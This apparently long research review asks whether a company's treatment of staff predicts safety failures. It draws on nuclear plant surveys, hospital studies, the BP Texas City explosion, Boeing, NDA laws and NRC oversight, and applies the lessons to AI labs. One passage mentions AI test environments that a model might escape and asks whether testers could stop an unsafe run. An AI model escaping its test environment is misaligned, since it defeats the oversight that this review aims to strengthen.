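The danger of the work is a confounder. Some questionnaires include questions about how risky the job is, and a roofer will report more risk than an accountant even if their managers are equally careful. Beus and colleagues found that questionnaires with more of these irrelevant questions had stronger correlations with past injuries.

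Unreported injuries cause the opposite error. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. If frightened workers hide more injuries, the link between a bad climate and injuries is stronger than it appears in the records.

### Nuclear plants

These studies measured injuries to workers, so they don't answer our question about harm to outsiders. Morrow and colleagues came closer by comparing staff survey answers with how well nuclear plants ran. Two of the three researchers worked for the US nuclear regulator, and the third for the industry's own safety body.

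In summer 2010 they surveyed randomly chosen staff at 63 sites, 97% of the American total, and received 2,876 usable responses. The 60 statements covered nine topics, including training, decision-making and willingness to raise concerns. The table shows how sites' average scores correlated with some of their results in the same year and the next. Negative correlations mean that sites with better scores had fewer problems. Correlations weaker than about 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

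| Outcome | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator by people at the site | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspectors' findings of problems the site had failed to identify or fix | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Injuries serious enough to restrict or stop someone's work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

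Morrow and colleagues checked 11 results for each of two years, and the overall survey score had a statistically significant correlation with 13 of the 22. If the score were unrelated to the results, we would expect about one significant correlation. Many of the results overlap, however, because a badly run plant has more shutdowns and also gets more attention from inspectors.

The willingness to raise concerns is the part of the survey closest to how a company treats its critics. It correlated at −0.31 with unplanned shutdowns the following year and −0.38 with complaints to the regulator. Staff who don't trust their managers with a concern may take it to the regulator instead. This fits the evidence from listed companies, where external whistleblowing was a bad sign and internal reporting was a good one.

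Injuries were the only outcome without a significant correlation with the overall score in either year. But in 2011 the correlation for injuries was almost as strong as the one for shutdowns, so the evidence isn't enough to conclude that the survey tracks dangers to the public and not everyday accidents.

Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey improves on a forecast based only on a plant's past record. A plant with many shutdowns in 2010 may have had both unhappy staff that summer and more shutdowns in 2011, in which case the regulator could have made the same forecast from the 2010 shutdowns alone. They also did not adjust for a plant's age, design or owner.

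None of these outcomes is a disaster, and disasters are too rare to study this way. Suppose a bad safety culture doubled a site's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. If half of the 63 sites had a bad culture, we would expect about one serious accident a century across all of them. Researchers therefore have to study smaller failures and assume these make a disaster more likely.

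### Hospitals

Deaths in hospitals are common enough to study directly. In *The link between the management of employees and patient mortality*, West, Borrill and colleagues (2002) asked personnel directors at 61 English hospitals how they managed staff. The researchers compared the answers with deaths after emergency surgery, deaths after hip fractures, and a general index of deaths adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis.

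Hospitals with more thorough staff appraisals, better training policies and more teamwork had fewer deaths. An overall score for six management practices accounted for 32% of the variation in death rates, after adjusting for hospital size, doctors per bed and the health of the local population. This figure is uncertain because only 21 hospitals supplied all six answers.

Appraisal, the regular review of each employee's work, had the strongest link to patient deaths. West and colleagues calculate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in appraisal was associated with 1,090 fewer deaths per 100,000 hip-fracture patients, or about 12% of the average. They used a coefficient of 0.494, but their results table gives 0.372. The smaller coefficient would imply about 820 fewer deaths, or 9%, which would still be a large effect if appraisals caused it.

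Appraisals may not have caused the lower death rates. Most of the deaths happened before or during the survey, so the study doesn't test whether appraisals predict later deaths. West and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals with few deaths may have more time for managing staff, or that good managers may be good at both managing staff and running patient care. Appraisals also don't necessarily protect critics, since a manager can appraise everyone on schedule and use the appraisals to punish people who complain.

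West and colleagues also cite an American study of hospitals with a reputation for attracting and keeping good nurses. Death rates there were 4.6% lower than at 195 comparison hospitals, after adjusting for patients' expected risk of dying. This somewhat supports using reputation among staff as evidence of safety, although good nurses may prefer hospitals that are already safe.

#### The NHS speak-up score

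From 2019 to 2021 the National Guardian's Office, which promotes speaking up in the NHS, combined four questions from the staff survey into a Freedom to Speak Up Index. *What does the Staff Survey tell us about speaking up* explains that the office switched to a score based on a revised set of questions after the survey changed. More than 600,000 people took part in the 2022 survey. About 72% said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 57% were confident that their organisation would address them. A promise not to retaliate could reassure staff who are afraid to speak up, but it wouldn't help those who expect managers to ignore them.

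Organisations with higher scores, on both the old index and its replacement, were more likely to receive a "good" or "outstanding" rating from the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English healthcare. The National Guardian's Office found a weaker link between scores and ratings for ambulance services, which also had the lowest speak-up scores.

Jonker (2021) analysed data from 129 hospital organisations in 2019. A model that included staff engagement, location, patients' deprivation and research activity explained 13% of the variation in inspectors' ratings, and engagement accounted for over half of that. Engagement is therefore a useful clue to the ratings, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

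Inspectors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of patient safety. Inspectors had recently downgraded some organisations for leadership problems that included a poor speak-up culture, so comparing speak-up scores with ratings partly compares speak-up culture with itself. The AI Safety Index has the same problem. Ratings can be out of date, too. The UK government's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* found that in July 2024, services rated "requires improvement" had waited an average of 360 days for another inspection.

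Speak-up scores change slowly. *Speaking up in healthcare* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports that eight of the ten highest-scoring organisations in 2021 were still in the top ten in 2022, and that the national score went from 6.46 to 6.45 out of 10 between 2023 and 2024. This stability makes organisations easier to compare, but a yearly survey may miss the sudden deterioration that the timing claim is about.

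### Why better teams reported more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), by the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson, found that better-led nursing teams had higher rates of medication errors. Edmondson had expected them to have lower rates. She studied eight units in two hospitals, where nurses answered a survey about their team and its manager while medical investigators recorded errors for six months.

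Edmondson suspected that these teams were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses discussed errors openly in the units with high recorded rates, while nurses in some other units hid them for fear of blame.

In Edmondson's study, the highest rate of recorded errors was about ten times the lowest. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how many errors teams made, since nobody knew how many went unrecorded. The study is strong evidence that fear can lower the number of errors recorded, as it can lower the number of complaints at an AI lab, but it doesn't prove that the better-led teams made fewer errors.

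Serious harm is harder to hide than minor errors, so the mix of reports can help show whether a unit is under-reporting. If two units each report one serious injury to a patient in a year, but one also reports 50 minor errors and the other only two, the unit with two is probably missing or hiding minor errors. An AI lab that disclosed one major security breach and no minor ones would deserve the same suspicion.

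### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Those who died were in or near temporary office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

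BP asked an independent panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine all five of its American refineries. The company had been making progress on personal safety, which means preventing injuries such as falls and burns. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling process safety risks, such as fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

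Injury rates misled BP because everyday injuries and explosions have different causes. A company can prevent falls with handrails, protective boots and reminders to take care on the stairs. Preventing an explosion requires working instruments, well-maintained equipment and enough trained operators, which cost more and produce no visible improvement in a normal year. A refinery can therefore reduce injuries while its equipment gets more dangerous. Injuries are also frequent enough to track monthly, whereas a refinery may go decades without a major explosion, through either care or luck.

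This is the best counterexample to the assurance claim, that good treatment of staff signals good safety conduct. Protecting workers from injury is good treatment by any standard, and BP's record on it was no guide to the risk of an explosion. (The victims were workers too, but the same hazard could have killed people outside the refinery.)

But the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation describes a staff survey that did show the danger. It was part of an assessment that the refinery's management had commissioned from a consultancy, the Telos Group, and more than a thousand workers answered it. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, Telos reported that workers were intensely afraid of a catastrophic accident and felt under pressure to put production first. The injury rate came from the same workforce but did not measure the risk of such an accident.

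Outsiders could not use the warning because they could not read the report. Managers did not act on the warning in time, much as OpenAI failed to act on early alerts before the Hugging Face attack.

The Baker panel also found large differences between BP's refineries. It concluded that BP had not created a trusting and open environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, but it praised the atmosphere at Cherry Point. A company-wide average would have hidden these differences, and an average for an AI lab could similarly hide a frightened testing team among hundreds of contented engineers. Distrust is also an imperfect predictor of accidents. Staff at Toledo and Whiting distrusted management too, but neither refinery had a disaster comparable to the one at Texas City in those years.

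### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture. The review panel told the US aviation regulator in February 2024 that senior managers viewed the safety culture differently from other employees, some of whom doubted that they could report concerns without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit of engineers who check aircraft on the regulator's behalf, but the panel thought managers could still punish them through decisions about pay and layoffs.

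In January 2024, a month before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The experts had been investigating fear of retaliation since 2023, before this failure, but had not yet published their conclusions. They began their investigation because of the crashes, as reporters begin theirs after a scandal at an AI lab. Boeing shows that fear and unsafe products can occur together at a company that builds complex technology, but not how often fear leads to a disaster.

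### Everyday accidents and rare disasters

The most promising staff measures cover the particular hazard that could cause a disaster and whether people can stop work or raise an alarm over it. The nuclear survey and the Telos survey both covered these topics. Measures of general contentment or workers' injuries have much less to do with the causes of an explosion.

| Staff measure | Everyday accidents | Rare disasters and their precursors |
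|---|---|---|
| Workers' injury rate | Records them directly, if staff report injuries | Misled BP about explosions |
| General job satisfaction | Weak link | No good evidence in these studies |
| Managers' commitment to safety | The most dependable predictor of injuries | Some link with nuclear plant failures |
| Willingness to raise concerns about the main hazard | No clear link at nuclear plants | Modest link with later reactor shutdowns |
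| Staff complaints to a regulator | Not tested here | More common at nuclear plants with weaker safety cultures |
| Number of errors reported | Can rise when staff feel safe | Ambiguous without knowing how many go unreported |

The evidence on disasters is much thinner than the evidence on injuries. It consists mainly of one survey of nuclear plants and a few accident investigations. Investigators rarely examine staff surveys from plants that haven't had a disaster.

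An AI lab's equivalent of the injury rate might be its number of minor product faults. The lab could reduce that number without making its test environments harder for a model to escape. To learn about the danger of escape, someone would have to ask the people who run the tests whether they could stop one that looked unsafe, and what happened to the last person who did.

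## What monitoring and gag clauses do to behaviour: experiments and changes in the law

The surveys and company records show which workplaces have more trouble, but not whether harsh treatment of staff causes any of it. To help find out, researchers have run experiments on monitoring. For gag clauses and retaliation, they have mostly relied on laws that changed in some American states but not in others.

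### Monitoring

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues found that monitoring employees can make them more likely to break rules, even though employers do it partly to prevent this. *Stripped of agency* (2023) reports their survey and experiment, and *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022) summarises both for managers.

In the survey, monitored employees were substantially more likely than unmonitored ones to break rules, for example by stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. That could easily be reverse causation, since a company with a theft problem has good reason to install cameras. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose which participants to tell they were under surveillance. Those participants were more likely to cheat on a test.

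Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of personal responsibility. People usually hold back from cheating because it conflicts with their own standards. When they are watched, they subconsciously start to feel that their conduct is the watcher's responsibility, and their own standards restrain them less. Employees who felt their employer treated them fairly were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility, so the same monitoring software could have different effects at two labs.

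The experiment supports the claim that monitoring can increase cheating more strongly than it supports this explanation, because an experimenter can randomly assign surveillance but not a sense of responsibility. Participants also risk very little by cheating on a researcher's test, while an engineer who hides a failed safeguard risks their career and might respond differently to surveillance.

Studies that pool earlier results suggest that monitoring usually has a small effect. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) found that monitoring was associated with slightly more stress and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as theft and deliberate slacking, but not with better performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that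 staff had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. Its later published version found that monitoring raises stress whatever form it takes, and found no evidence that it improves performance.

*Electronic Performance Monitoring and Employee Job Performance*, a call-centre study, is a possible exception to the average. It found that employees whose calls were assessed at shorter intervals handled them better. But the intervals were not assigned at random, so supervisors may have had reasons for assessing some people more often.

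These studies mostly cover productivity tracking, which measures how hard or how well people work. They apply fairly well to the software that xAI reportedly told Grok's tutors to install, but very little to security logging, such as a record of who copied a lab's model weights. Such a record isn't used to judge anybody's work, and most researchers would rarely think about it, so these studies aren't a good reason to mark a lab down for keeping one.

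Searching staff messages for the source of a leak is another kind of monitoring. The obvious danger is that employees stop telling anyone about problems, which neither the cheating experiment nor the pooled results on stress and performance measured.

### How much do NDAs suppress?

There is better evidence on whether NDAs keep employees silent. About 57% of American employees have signed one. Many of these contracts also forbid criticism, so researchers usually study nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms together.

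Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, found that industries where more people had signed NDAs had higher average Glassdoor ratings, with a correlation of 0.61. This correlation could arise even if NDAs are not a sign of a good employer. The NDAs may have kept bad reviews off the site. They are also most common in finance and professional services, where pay is high, and less common in restaurants and construction.

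Three new laws made it possible to distinguish between these explanations. Between January 2019 and January 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work, though NDAs could still protect trade secrets.

Sockin and colleagues checked whether ratings in the three states with the new laws changed more in industries with many NDAs than in industries with few. A simple before-and-after comparison would also have picked up the effects of other rules against harassment that those states were passing. Ratings in the two groups of industries might have been diverging across the whole country, so the researchers also subtracted the change in the same gap in states without such a law. This method, called a triple-difference design, can mislead only if something else happened in those three states, at about that time, and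 mainly in the industries with many NDAs.

In an industry with average NDA use, the laws lowered ratings by 4.7%, or about 0.16 stars out of five. The version published in 2026 estimates a fall of about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose 24%. The reviews' "cons" sections got 8% longer, while the "pros" sections stayed the same length.

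The rise in harassment mentions gives a rough idea of how much the NDAs had suppressed. If 100 reviews mentioned harassment under the old rules and 124 would have done so under the new ones, then 24 of the 124, or about one in five, were missing.

The main threat to this estimate is publicity, which may have made workers more outspoken. The laws followed the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, and news coverage of NDAs in the three states peaked shortly before the laws took effect. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for two years of earlier coverage, the estimated effect on ratings shrank by about a fifth, so publicity doesn't seem to explain most of it. Among people who left a poor rating, the share who hid their job title also fell by 23%, as we would expect if they were less afraid of retaliation.

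The estimate of 0.16 stars also depends on the assumption that the laws would have changed nothing in an industry without NDAs. The researchers had no such industry to observe. Even construction, which had the fewest NDAs, had them for 41% of workers, compared with 70% in professional services. The observed gap between two such industries was closer to 0.08 stars.

#### Newspapers and regulators

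Talking to a journalist is riskier than posting an anonymous review. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared press coverage of 2,293 companies from 2018 to 2021, contrasting those based in the same three states with those based elsewhere.

After the laws, the average company in the three states had about 0.24 more articles written about it each quarter than it otherwise would have, or roughly one more a year on top of an average of about 16. The increase came from articles about subjects such as lawsuits, crime and social responsibility. Financial news, which the laws didn't affect, stayed the same. Among non-financial articles, only negative ones became more common, and more articles cited employees as sources.

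Holstead and colleagues assign each company to the state of its headquarters, although many of its employees may work elsewhere. California's big technology companies also attracted a lot of critical coverage in those years for other reasons. Comparing companies within the same industry reduces that problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

The increase in non-financial news came mainly from companies with large workforces, where it is harder to work out who talked. This is discouraging for AI labs, because if only six people knew about a skipped test, their manager could still guess who had described it, even if the law allowed them to.

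Reports to regulators may also have risen, though the evidence is less consistent. Sockin and colleagues estimate that sexual harassment complaints to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose 26% after the laws. The increase was 33% for men and 16% for women, though the figure for women could be due to chance. Inspections prompted by complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, rose by an estimated 43%, but that could also be due to chance, and the pandemic gave workers many new reasons to complain. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, reports a statistically significant increase in OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

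#### What this implies for a lab

If a gag clause silences one in five former employees who would otherwise speak, as the harassment figures suggest, it would lower each person's chance of going public from, say, 30% to 24%. If ten people know about a hazard, the chance that at least one speaks would fall only from 97% to 94%. If two people know, it would fall from 51% to 42%. A clause of average strength would therefore rarely keep a widely known problem secret, but it could easily hide one that only a few people had seen.

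OpenAI's exit agreements were probably much stronger than average, because they put millions of dollars at stake and critics of an AI lab usually need to give their names to be believed. If so, one in five is too low.

The three laws would also have helped a worried lab employee less than they helped victims of harassment. California's, the broadest, protects people who talk about unlawful acts in the workplace. But cutting a safety test from months to days is usually lawful, so a researcher who wanted to describe it would still have had to worry about breaching their contract.

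### Clauses that nobody enforces

A company can leave a gag clause in its contracts and say it will never enforce it. Noncompetes, which forbid employees to leave for a competitor, provide evidence on whether such a statement frees anyone to speak. Employers ask people to sign them both in states that enforce them and in states that don't.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a nationally representative survey of 11,500 people in the labour force. People with a noncompete were less likely than those without one to change jobs, and more likely to avoid competitors when they did. This was also true in states whose courts would not enforce the contract.

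The law seems to make little difference because most people don't know what it is. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new research, a later study by Prescott and Starr found that about 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes believed the clauses were enforceable, as did about 70% in states that don't enforce them.

Employers did not assign the noncompetes at random, and may ask for them mainly from people with good jobs and valuable knowledge, who would have stayed anyway. The study by Starr and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the studies of NDA laws. Still, the misunderstanding about the law is a plausible reason why unenforceable noncompetes might keep people from leaving.

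The same reasoning applies to lifetime nondisparagement clauses like the one at Google DeepMind. Staff are more likely to hear about a promise from their employer than about a state law, but the promise protects them less because future managers can abandon it. Someone who left two years ago may never have seen the announcement.

An outsider should therefore give a lab only partial credit for saying it won't enforce a clause. The amount of credit depends on whether former staff have the promise in writing and believe it.

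### The cost of retaliation and the value of a reward

Employees without a gag clause may still keep quiet because they can't afford to lose their jobs. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from being fired. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator.

Violations and penalties rose along with complaints, so at least some of the extra complaints were about real hazards. The effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. That fits the idea that fear had been keeping people quiet.

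The main weakness of this evidence is that states don't raise benefits at random. A state might raise them when its economy is changing in ways that also affect safety, such as when factories are hiring many inexperienced workers. The effect is concentrated in companies with poor employee relations, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Unemployment benefits would make little difference to a senior AI researcher, who has far more to lose in unvested shares. The finding is more relevant to contractors and to the people who grade a model's answers, some of whom see its failures before anyone else.

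*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied American court decisions that increased the financial incentive to report fraud against the government. After these decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, which suggests that the additional lawsuits weren't mostly worthless.

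Rewards might also stop misconduct before there is anything to report. The Dodd-Frank Act introduced a federal programme that pays whistleblowers for information about securities fraud. Its effect is hard to study because it applied to every listed American company at almost the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022) based their comparison on earlier state laws. Some states already paid people who exposed fraud that harmed the state's pension fund investments, so companies with such a fund among their shareholders already faced the threat of paid whistleblowers, while for other companies the threat was new.

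Berger and Lee compared the two groups using the F-score, which estimates the risk of accounting fraud from a company's published accounts. The scores of the newly exposed companies fell further, by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work*. In an earlier dissertation, Lee estimated that the state laws themselves reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

Like unusual accruals, the F-score doesn't depend on anyone being caught. But it measures only warning signs of fraud, so the score could also fall because managers got better at hiding fraud. Dodd-Frank also changed many other financial rules, which may have affected the two groups of companies differently.

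### From silence to harm

It is much harder to show that silencing staff makes a company more dangerous. The closest evidence is an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, which studies 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020. It compares sites of the same company in states with and without the new laws, so differences between companies can't explain the results.

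Injuries fell by about 6% at worksites in states that restricted NDAs, and safety violations also fell. The suggested reason is that employers who can no longer hide bad conditions have to improve them to recruit. This would be direct evidence that gag clauses lead to harm, at least for employees.

However, hours worked at those sites also fell, by about 4%. People who work fewer hours have fewer accidents, so injuries per hour fell by only about 2.5%, which may be due to chance. deHaan and colleagues count the shorter hours as another improvement in working conditions. But the states with new laws included California and New York, which had strict pandemic closures, and closing a site for a month reduces both hours and injuries regardless of its contracts. Many of the laws also dealt mainly with sexual harassment, and it isn't obvious why they would prevent falls and burns.

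By contrast, Koenraadt and colleagues (2025), cited by deHaan and colleagues, found that when employees complained about safety on Glassdoor, inspections prompted by whistleblowers became less common and employers did not improve their safety measures. Some employees may have posted a review instead of calling the regulator. If so, giving staff more freedom to complain in public could sometimes reduce the pressure on a company.

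The table sets out how far the evidence reaches at each step.

| Step | Evidence of cause and effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gag clauses reduce public criticism by staff | Good, from reviews and news after three state laws | The laws came during a wave of publicity |
| Clauses still silence people when nobody would enforce them | Indirect, from noncompetes | People who sign may differ from people who don't |
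| Gag clauses reduce reports to regulators | Some, from harassment complaints and safety inspections | The pandemic changed what people complained about |
| Fear of losing a job reduces reports to regulators | Good, from increases in unemployment benefits | States don't raise benefits at random |
| Gag clauses lead to more injuries among staff | Early and disputed | Hours worked fell as well |
| Gag clauses lead to harm outside the company | None in these studies | Berger and Lee studied rewards, and estimated fraud risk rather than fraud |

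None of this research looked at AI labs, but researchers could test in other industries whether gag clauses endanger the public. Chemical spills and product recalls have known dates, and investigators can often trace them to a particular plant. If they became less common at plants in states that restricted NDAs after the restrictions took effect, compared with the same companies' plants elsewhere, that would be the first good evidence that gag clauses put the public at risk.

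## How nuclear and financial regulators use the treatment of staff as evidence

Some regulators investigate how companies treat staff who raise concerns, without waiting for proof that silencing them endangers the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done so since the 1990s and has used statistics to test its methods. Financial regulators in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States also consider how companies treat staff, but in different ways.

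### How the NRC investigates a frightened workplace

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects nuclear plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the NRC. It calls a workplace "chilled" if employees don't feel free to do this. In a 1996 policy, the NRC warned that workers may keep quiet if they merely believe that a colleague suffered for speaking up.

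An inquiry can start with staff complaints or a court ruling. Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant* reports that complaints to the NRC about Wolf Creek, a plant in Kansas, had been rising since 2010, and that 19 of them concerned the freedom to raise safety issues. The NRC sent the plant a "chilling effects letter" in August 2013. In another case, a court found that a contractor for the utility PSEG had fired a security manager for questioning staffing practices. The NRC gave PSEG 30 days to report how it would stop the firing from discouraging other staff, according to Utility Dive.

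The NRC uses these letters to demand an explanation before it decides whether to act. It told the operator of a research reactor in Missouri to reply under oath within 60 days so that the agency could determine what actions, "if any", to take.

The NRC can also send inspectors. The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021) sets out what they should examine.

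| Evidence | What inspectors do |
|---|---|
| Records from the past 18 months | Read complaints to the NRC and to the plant, and check whether the plant fixed the problems |
| Individual interviews | Talk to the people who complained, their managers and a few randomly chosen colleagues |
| Focus groups | Question 8 to 12 randomly chosen people from one team, with supervisors in separate groups |
| Meetings and briefings | Watch how supervisors treat their staff |
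| The plant's own culture surveys | Check whether the results match what staff say in interviews |

Choosing people at random keeps managers from sending only contented employees and keeps a few angry ones from dominating the results. Inspectors ask whether anyone who reported a concern was met with a bad reaction, and whether any recent event could have discouraged people from reporting. They also ask about overtime, because people under schedule pressure may hesitate to report a problem that would cause a delay. The public report combines the answers so that readers can't identify who gave them. An inspection takes up to about 80 hours of inspectors' time.

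The inspectors can conclude that staff are afraid without deciding whether the company illegally punished anyone. Retaliation is a separate offence under federal rules, and proving it requires evidence about a particular case. OpenAI's three dismissals in 2026 also raise separate questions about whether staff are afraid and whether the company retaliated. Staff interviews could answer the first even if the company's motive stayed in dispute.

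### Millstone

In October 1996, the NRC ordered independent oversight of how the operator of Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut with three reactors, treated employees who raised concerns. The operator had failed for several years to make sure that the plant complied with NRC rules, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). In August, the NRC had already ordered an outside check on faults in the plant's design and operation.

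The NRC (1998) later explained that the company could not restart any reactor until it submitted a plan to resolve employees' safety concerns and protect staff from retaliation. The company also had to hire outside overseers who had never worked on Millstone. They reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers couldn't soften the findings before the regulator saw them.

The NRC issued two orders, so it did not treat good staff relations as proof that the reactors were sound. A plant could have repaired its equipment without easing its staff's fear, or the reverse.

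Nobody had an objective test for whether the fear had gone. In 1997 NEAC, a state advisory council on nuclear energy, called the question "still a subjective judgement" and noted that some employees still didn't feel comfortable reporting concerns to management. In May 1998 the NRC's commissioners agreed that the company had improved enough to support restarting one reactor, but kept the overseers in place (NRC, 1999). The NRC closed the order in 1999.

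That year the NRC also concluded that the company had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995 for raising safety concerns. The NRC appointed a team to review three dismissals from 1996 only after its own inspector general questioned how NRC staff had handled them. The team found too little evidence of discrimination. If the NRC had waited for proof of retaliation, it would have acted six years after the first case.

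Even so, the NRC's order came late, at least three years after the retaliation began, and by 1996 the plant had serious technical problems. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), a report by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes Millstone's severe safety problems to its staff's fear of raising concerns. That would explain the case, but managers who neglected both their staff and their equipment would explain it equally well.

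### Did the NRC's method give early warnings?

The NRC assigns each plant to a column based on its performance data and inspection findings. Plants in Column 1 get routine oversight, and those in Column 4 have serious or repeated problems. Inspectors also tag most findings with a likely cause, such as poor decision-making or failure to fix known faults. One of these tags is for fear of speaking up, but *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) reports that inspectors used it only three times in 15 years of data.

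McKenna's team checked whether plants in Column 1 with many tags got worse. Of those with at least 14 "human performance" tags in a year, 42% moved to a column with closer oversight the following year, compared with 18% of the rest. Of those with at least six tags about finding and fixing problems, 43% moved, compared with 17% of the rest.

About a tenth of plants had 14 or more human performance tags, which implies that roughly 20% of all the plants moved. A high count is therefore a useful warning, since it should raise the forecast chance of a move from 20% to 42%. A lower count gives almost no assurance, because it should reduce that chance only to 18%.

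They are also weak evidence about the treatment of staff. Inspectors attach tags to faults they have found, and about 80% of minor findings carry one, so the number of tags at a plant largely reflects the number of faults found there. Past faults may therefore account for most of the tags' predictive power, as past violations did for listed companies.

The case histories include successes and failures. At one plant, the NRC asked the company to check whether staff in the radiation protection department were reluctant to raise concerns. The company confirmed the problem and fixed it before the department's performance declined. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, inspectors documented concerns about safety culture as early as 2016, but the plant still fell to Column 3 in 2020. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the NRC used every option its culture programme allowed without achieving lasting improvement.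 Two other plants fell to Column 3 with no earlier signs of sustained cultural problems.

McKenna rated the programme highly effective for plants in Column 4 but only partially effective for those in Columns 1 and 2, where a warning would be most valuable. None of the five plants that received the NRC's full culture assessment after reaching Column 4 had since returned to Column 3 or 4, but that record is less impressive because two of them, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, had closed.

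The best-known case of regulators missing a weak safety culture is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where workers discovered severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. Investigators identified that culture as the root cause. The NRC had already been checking the plant's arrangements for handling employees' concerns, but those checks had not revealed the problems. The NRC responded by expanding its oversight of safety culture.

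#### Complaints about subjectivity

In 2004 the NRC's commissioners told their staff not to survey plant employees and to rely on more objective evidence, such as inspectors' observations. But inspectors also use judgement when they choose which of 23 tags to attach to a finding. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, explains that several tags may fit one finding, and that inspectors and companies spend more time on the choice as a plant approaches the threshold for further action.

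The thresholds may also be too high. Since 2015 the NRC has required six findings with the same cause, rather than four, to identify most "themes", and a theme must persist before it becomes a formal issue. The old threshold would have produced 89 themes, but the new rules produced 18 and led to only two formal issues. NRC staff think the small number of formal issues shows that companies correct problems without formal action, while some inspectors think it makes the programme ineffective. Minor findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, largely because the NRC changed how it screened them. A plant could therefore receive fewer tags without its culture improving.

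Some critics wanted to abolish the programme because companies already monitor their own safety culture. Gavrilas recommended keeping it but replacing the 23 tags with three broad categories, one of which covers the freedom to raise concerns. The commissioners agreed in January 2026 and asked staff to reconsider the thresholds (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Inspectors will have less to argue about, but the advice companies get will be less specific. A wider overhaul that spring will also leave fewer minor findings to categorise (American Nuclear Society, *NRC adopts ROP updates*).

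### The Dutch central bank in the boardroom

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, looks for problems higher up the organisation. According to DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, it concluded from the 2008 financial crisis that checking banks' figures was not enough, so in 2010 it also began supervising their behaviour and culture. Its examiners read documents such as board minutes, survey and interview people at the bank, and sit in on board meetings. They might notice, for example, that directors who privately doubt a risky plan never challenge the chief executive. They discuss such patterns with the board and press it to change them. DNB relies mainly on persuasion but can impose sanctions.

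A bank's policy may promise open discussion even though nobody disagrees in its boardroom, and a regulator can see this by observing a meeting. Directors know that the regulator is watching and may behave better than usual, but comparing the meeting with the interviews and survey answers makes it harder for them to give a false impression.

DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) draws on examinations of behaviour and culture at 19 banks since 2015. DNB carried out most of them because it already had concerns. The work needs specialists. FINSIA, an Australasian finance body, reported that a DNB team of 13 experts had carried out 100 assessments over eight years, and that most revealed patterns that could create risks. The team's head, Wijnand Nuijts, said the method was no panacea.

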